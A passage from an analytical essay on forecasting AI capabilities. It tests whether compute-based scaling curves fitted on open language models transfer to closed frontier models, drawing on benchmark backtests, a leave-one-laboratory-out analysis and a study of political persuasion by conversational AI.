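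The gap between open and closed models is probably somewhat wider on tests that open developers can't prepare for, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. A better comparison would use public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty, and run every model with the same harness.

If the true difference were two months, as AISI's figures for 2025 suggest, it would equal about 2.3 ECI points on the recent trend. At the rate the Llama families improved with compute, a model would need 1.4 to 2 times the training compute to gain that many points. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about a closed model's actual compute.

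## Fitting on open models and predicting closed ones

Researchers can check each premise separately, but a forecaster relies on all of them at once, and an error in one can cancel an error in another. A curve that ignores a closed developer's better data might still give the right answer if outsiders have overestimated the developer's compute. A direct test of the whole inference would have four steps:

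1. Fit the curve on open models only, and fix its coefficients before looking at any closed model's score.
2. Estimate the closed models' training compute from hardware, cost or disclosure, never from benchmark scores.
3. Predict each closed model's score on the same benchmark, with the same test software and a similar inference budget.
4. Leave out each open family in turn, refit the curve, predict that family, and compare the errors with those for the closed models.

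The last step helps distinguish a failure to transfer to closed models from a curve that predicts new families poorly in general. If the curve misses both GPT-5 and unseen open families by ten points, the problem isn't that GPT-5 is closed. The comparison is fairest for the largest open families, because predicting them also requires some extrapolation.

Llama 2 and GPT-4 allow a small version of this test. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. The estimate comes from reports about hardware, so it doesn't depend on scores. At that scale, the Llama 2 line predicts an MMLU score of 90 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4. Among other open models, Llama 1 7B scored about 3 points below the line. MPT and Falcon, which used at least half as much compute as Llama 2 7B, scored more than 11 points below it. The line therefore predicted GPT-4 about as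 well as it predicted Llama 1 7B, and better than it predicted MPT or Falcon.

The test wasn't demanding. If the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the prediction ranges from 77 to 96 percent. GPT-4's score was also public long before this calculation.

Testing more closed models would help, but few have usable compute figures. Suppose a forecaster uses six: GPT-4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and Grok 4. If models scatter around the curve as widely as Mertens and colleagues found among major developers, and each compute estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten, the average prediction error across the six has a 95 percent margin of error equivalent to a factor of five in compute. Such a test could detect a tenfold efficiency advantage among closed developers but would probably miss a threefold one.

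Ruan's team held out GPT-4 and Claude 2 but predicted their agent scores from their other benchmark scores, not from compute. Parts of other studies come closer to testing whether scaling laws fitted on open models predict closed ones.

### The same shape, possibly with different constants

Zhang and colleagues extended their work on capability boundaries to frontier models, many of them closed. They fitted their S-shaped boundary to Epoch AI's results for models with known compute on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science test GPQA. They also fitted a more flexible curve, which can bend anywhere as long as it never falls. The two curves were largely similar, which the team took as support for the S-curve at the frontier.

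The team fitted this curve to the frontier models instead of reusing the constants from the open leaderboard. The comparison therefore tests whether the curves for the two groups of models have the same shape, but not whether the same constants fit both.

The difference matters for forecasting. The invented Developer B from earlier scores 69 percent at 10^25 FLOP, where open models score 50 percent. An S-curve refitted to B's models would match them perfectly, but a forecast from the curve fitted to open models would be 19 points too low.

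Agreement between the two fitted curves is also weak evidence about the shape, because the frontier sample is much smaller than the leaderboard. With few data points, a flexible curve can capture little that the S-curve misses.

The results on mathematics are less favorable. On MATH Level 5, the boundary rises with compute for open models but not for frontier models, perhaps because newer models with more reasoning training have overtaken larger, older ones. The curve fitted on open models would probably have misjudged how the frontier models compared with one another.

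The existing data could support a better test: run open models on GPQA Diamond, fit a curve to their results, and then plot the closed models against that curve without refitting it. The test would have to exclude closed models whose compute figures came from benchmark scores.

### How large the errors are on open models

For the comparison in step 4, we need to know how well a compute curve predicts unseen open models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this. They sorted 38 open models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard by release date and divided them into four groups. They then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it on all the earlier groups.

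They compared six methods, each starting from either training compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. The others first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it to a score with an S-curve. That measure is either the first principal component of the benchmark scores, as in Ruan's method, or the model's *Elo rating* on Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two models and pick the better one.

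The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points. It covers only models that had the best score so far for their compute or date.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 10 to 12 points is therefore normal for a compute curve, even when every model is open and the forecast covers only a few months. If a curve fitted on open models is off by ten points for a closed model, that error is not evidence that closed models are different.

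Pimpale and colleagues warn that their prediction errors are noisy because few models set a new best score in each period. They held out later models, not whole families, so they could fit a method to Qwen1.5 before predicting Qwen2.5. Some of the data also look wrong. Their table gives Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 1 percent on MATH Level 5 and the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B 17 percent, which probably reflects how the test software read the answers more than mathematical ability.

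Pimpale and colleagues' compute measure also can't be applied to most closed models, because it requires the number of parameters and training tokens, which closed developers rarely disclose. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. To adjust for this, Pimpale and colleagues use Hoffmann's loss formula to find the least compute that would have reached the same loss.

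Release date predicted the best models more accurately than compute in two of the three rows. But when the team tested each measure on all the models directly, date did worst, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute. Companies often release small, weak models, so release date is a poor predictor of an arbitrary model's performance. For the best model available, it reflects both growth in compute and improvements in training methods.

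### Forecasting closed agents by date

Pimpale and colleagues dropped compute from their frontier forecast because developers no longer published it for most models. Instead, they predicted Elo ratings from release dates and agent scores from Elo ratings, much as Epoch AI's ECI trend uses dates. Of their 17 models, 11 were closed, so the forecast does not extrapolate from open models to closed ones. It does show how well a smooth curve predicts closed models about a year ahead.

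They made "low-elicitation" forecasts, which use only results from their own simple agent software, and "high-elicitation" forecasts, which also use the best public results. The choice makes a big difference because Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, when run with their software and 62.2 percent with the best public software.

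| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | – |

On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was at least six points too high, a smaller error than those in the backtest. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores for 34 models released up to March 2026, and the best scores were about 81 percent. Developers reported most of these scores themselves, presumably using software suited to their models, so the high forecast is the right one to compare them with. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their method ignored the growing use of inference compute.

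The low forecast of 54 percent isn't comparable to the 81 percent figure, so the gap between them doesn't show that the forecast was too pessimistic. Testing the forecast would require running the newer models with the original simple software, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per problem.

SWE-bench Verified has also since lost credibility, so 81 percent is a doubtful measure of ability. If some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, the highest achievable score is below the curve's upper limit of 100 percent, and the forecast would be too high even if models had improved exactly as predicted.

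The other two forecasts have such wide intervals that almost any result would be compatible with them. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Their high-elicitation interval for a score of 90 percent on Cybench runs from April 2026 to April 2029.

### Leaving out a whole laboratory

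Amin comes closer to testing transfer between developers, although the method doesn't use compute. Across the 34 models, from 10 laboratories, the fitted relation between scores in percent is

GPQA Diamond = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified + 46.4.

Amin tested the line by leaving out one developer at a time, refitting it on the others, and predicting the missing developer's GPQA scores. The average error was 6.5 points for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic. The error for DeepSeek, whose models are open, falls between those for the closed developers, so these four results don't suggest that open developers are easier to predict.

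The errors are also large for this benchmark. The published correlation (0.72) and typical miss (8.2 points) imply that the GPQA scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, guessing the average for every model would give a mean error of about 9 points. The mean error for the four held-out laboratories is 9.2 points, so knowing a model's coding score seems to have helped little or not at all.

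Amin also reports that five models released after the data collection ended fell within the line's 95 percent prediction interval. That interval extends 16.2 points on each side of the line. For a model that scores 81 on SWE-bench Verified, it runs from 72 to 104 percent, so no possible score could fall above it.

These results are preliminary because they come from a single author, rest mostly on self-reported scores, and mix open and closed models in every fit. Changing only the inference setting of GPT-5.4 moved it by 7.8 points relative to the fitted line, about as much as some of the errors between laboratories.

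### A near-direct test on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the direct test, though it measures political persuasion rather than performance on the usual benchmarks. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In the treatment groups, a language model tried to change the participant's mind about a political issue in conversation. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion, on a 100-point scale, between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

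This outcome avoids several problems with benchmark scores. It has no answer key that could leak into the training data. Every model also had the same task, with persuasion strategies assigned at random from the same set.

The study separates the effects of scale and post-training better than most. The researchers took open base models, from Qwen1.5 0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, and gave them all the same conversational training on 100,000 examples. They compared these with models post-trained by their own developers. The second group includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, but also two open Qwen models with Alibaba's post-training, so the comparison isn't strictly between open and closed models.

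Among the uniformly tuned models, ten times more compute added 1.83 points of persuasion (95 percent interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among the developer-tuned models, it added 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). The second estimate is so imprecise that, taken alone, the true slope could be zero or the same as for the uniformly tuned models. A direct comparison found a barely significant difference between the two slopes.

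Hackenburg and colleagues report enough data to roughly predict the closed models' results from the open ones, though they didn't do so themselves. With uniform tuning, Llama 3.1 8B shifted opinions by about 6 points. The predictions below start from that value and add 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in compute, without using results from any closed model.

| Closed model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Predicted effect (points) | Measured effect (points) |
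|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 11.1 | 9.1 |

The prediction errors average almost zero, and the typical miss is 1.3 points. But individual errors are large when converted to compute. The newer GPT-4o was as persuasive as the line fitted on open models predicts for a model with 28 times its compute, and Grok 3 was only as persuasive as the line predicts for a model with a thirteenth of its compute.

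The good average could easily be luck. There are only four results, the starting value is a rounded figure for one model, and the open and closed measurements come from different experiments. The compute estimate for GPT-4o isn't independent, because Epoch AI originally derived it from benchmark scores. The figure for GPT-4.5, ten times GPT-4's compute, comes from industry insiders. Epoch's current estimate is almost twice as high, but using it would raise the prediction by only half a point, because persuasion rises so slowly with compute.

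The calculation also does not include the comparison with held-out open families. Hackenburg and colleagues did test predictions on held-out results, but only to choose between a straight line and a more flexible curve.

Post-training mattered more than any plausible error in the compute estimates. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to have the same scale, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. On the researchers' pooled line for all models, which rises 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain would take about 160 times as much compute. A curve based only on pre-training compute can't predict both versions correctly.

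Outsiders can close part of this gap. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 to about 9 points, level with the older GPT-4o, but added only 0.6 points on average to the developer-tuned models. A forecaster who compared closed models with Llama without this second model would see a gap that modest extra work could remove.

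### Beyond the largest open model

Even a curve that transfers perfectly from open to closed models may fail at larger scale, and most open datasets end well below the training compute of closed frontier models. In Pimpale's data, the dense model with the most compute is Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Hackenburg's open models reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 64 times the compute of Qwen2.5-72B and 13 times the maximum among Hackenburg's open models.

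Forecasters can test transfer and extrapolation separately to some extent. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably used less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, so predicting them requires no extrapolation if the fit includes the Llama model. Fitting a curve on small open models and predicting Llama 3.1 405B tests extrapolation without involving a closed developer. But there are few open models at the high end of compute. In Hackenburg's sample, the next-largest open model used only about a sixth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

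A good fit within the range of the data doesn't determine what happens outside it. The table compares three invented curves for open models trained with 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP. The first is the line from earlier examples, with a ceiling of 100 percent. The second has a ceiling of 70 percent, with its other constants set to match the first curve at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The third follows the first up to 10^25 FLOP, then continues at the flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found for larger models.

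| Training compute (FLOP) | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% | Flatter slope above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| 10^23 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 10^24 | 31% | 33% | 31% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10^26 | 69% | 61% | 61% |
| 10^27 | 83% | 67% | 72% |

Inside the range, the curves differ by at most two points, far less than the ordinary scatter between models. At 10^27 FLOP, they differ by up to 17 points. A forecaster's assumption about the ceiling can therefore matter more than the data. Zhang's team estimates the ceiling from the data, while Pimpale's team fixes it at 100 percent for every benchmark except RE-Bench.

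Knowing why scores rise with scale can help with this choice. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested single written messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural log of parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Adding quadratic or cubic terms didn't improve the fit, so a straight line looked adequate.

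The researchers then scored the messages for coherence and for whether they stayed on topic and argued the assigned position. Larger models did better on these basics, and after adjusting for them the effect of size was no longer significant. The best closed models already had perfect marks. If the basics explain the whole trend, a model ten times larger would gain nothing, not 2.9 points. The straight line gives no warning of this, because it fits the existing models equally well under either explanation. (GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were part of the fit, at an assumed 300 billion parameters each, so the study didn't test a prediction for either.)

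Some tasks don't follow a steady curve even within the fitted range. Lourie and colleagues reported in 2025 that only 18 of 46 tasks (39 percent) followed a predictable trend. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

The 61 percent figure comes from controlled runs that relate task scores to pre-training loss, not to compute, so it doesn't mean that 61 percent of forecasts about closed models will fail. The irregular group also includes "breakthrough" tasks whose scores follow a steep S-curve, and Ruan's team could often predict such curves with data from dozens of models. Lourie and colleagues (2026) add that choosing the metric carefully removes some, but not all, of the irregularity.

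In one of the 2025 examples, a group of models showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because their losses were too similar. A more varied group did show a trend. Closed frontier models also cover a narrow range of losses, so a flat line through their scores doesn't prove that scale has stopped helping. In another example, scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean scaling law in one set-up but rose and fell in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

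Lourie and colleagues recommend plotting the data and checking the fit for each task before relying on a scaling law. These checks can test the fit only over the range of compute that open models cover. If a closed model has ten times the compute of any open one, the checks can't detect a change in the trend beyond that range.
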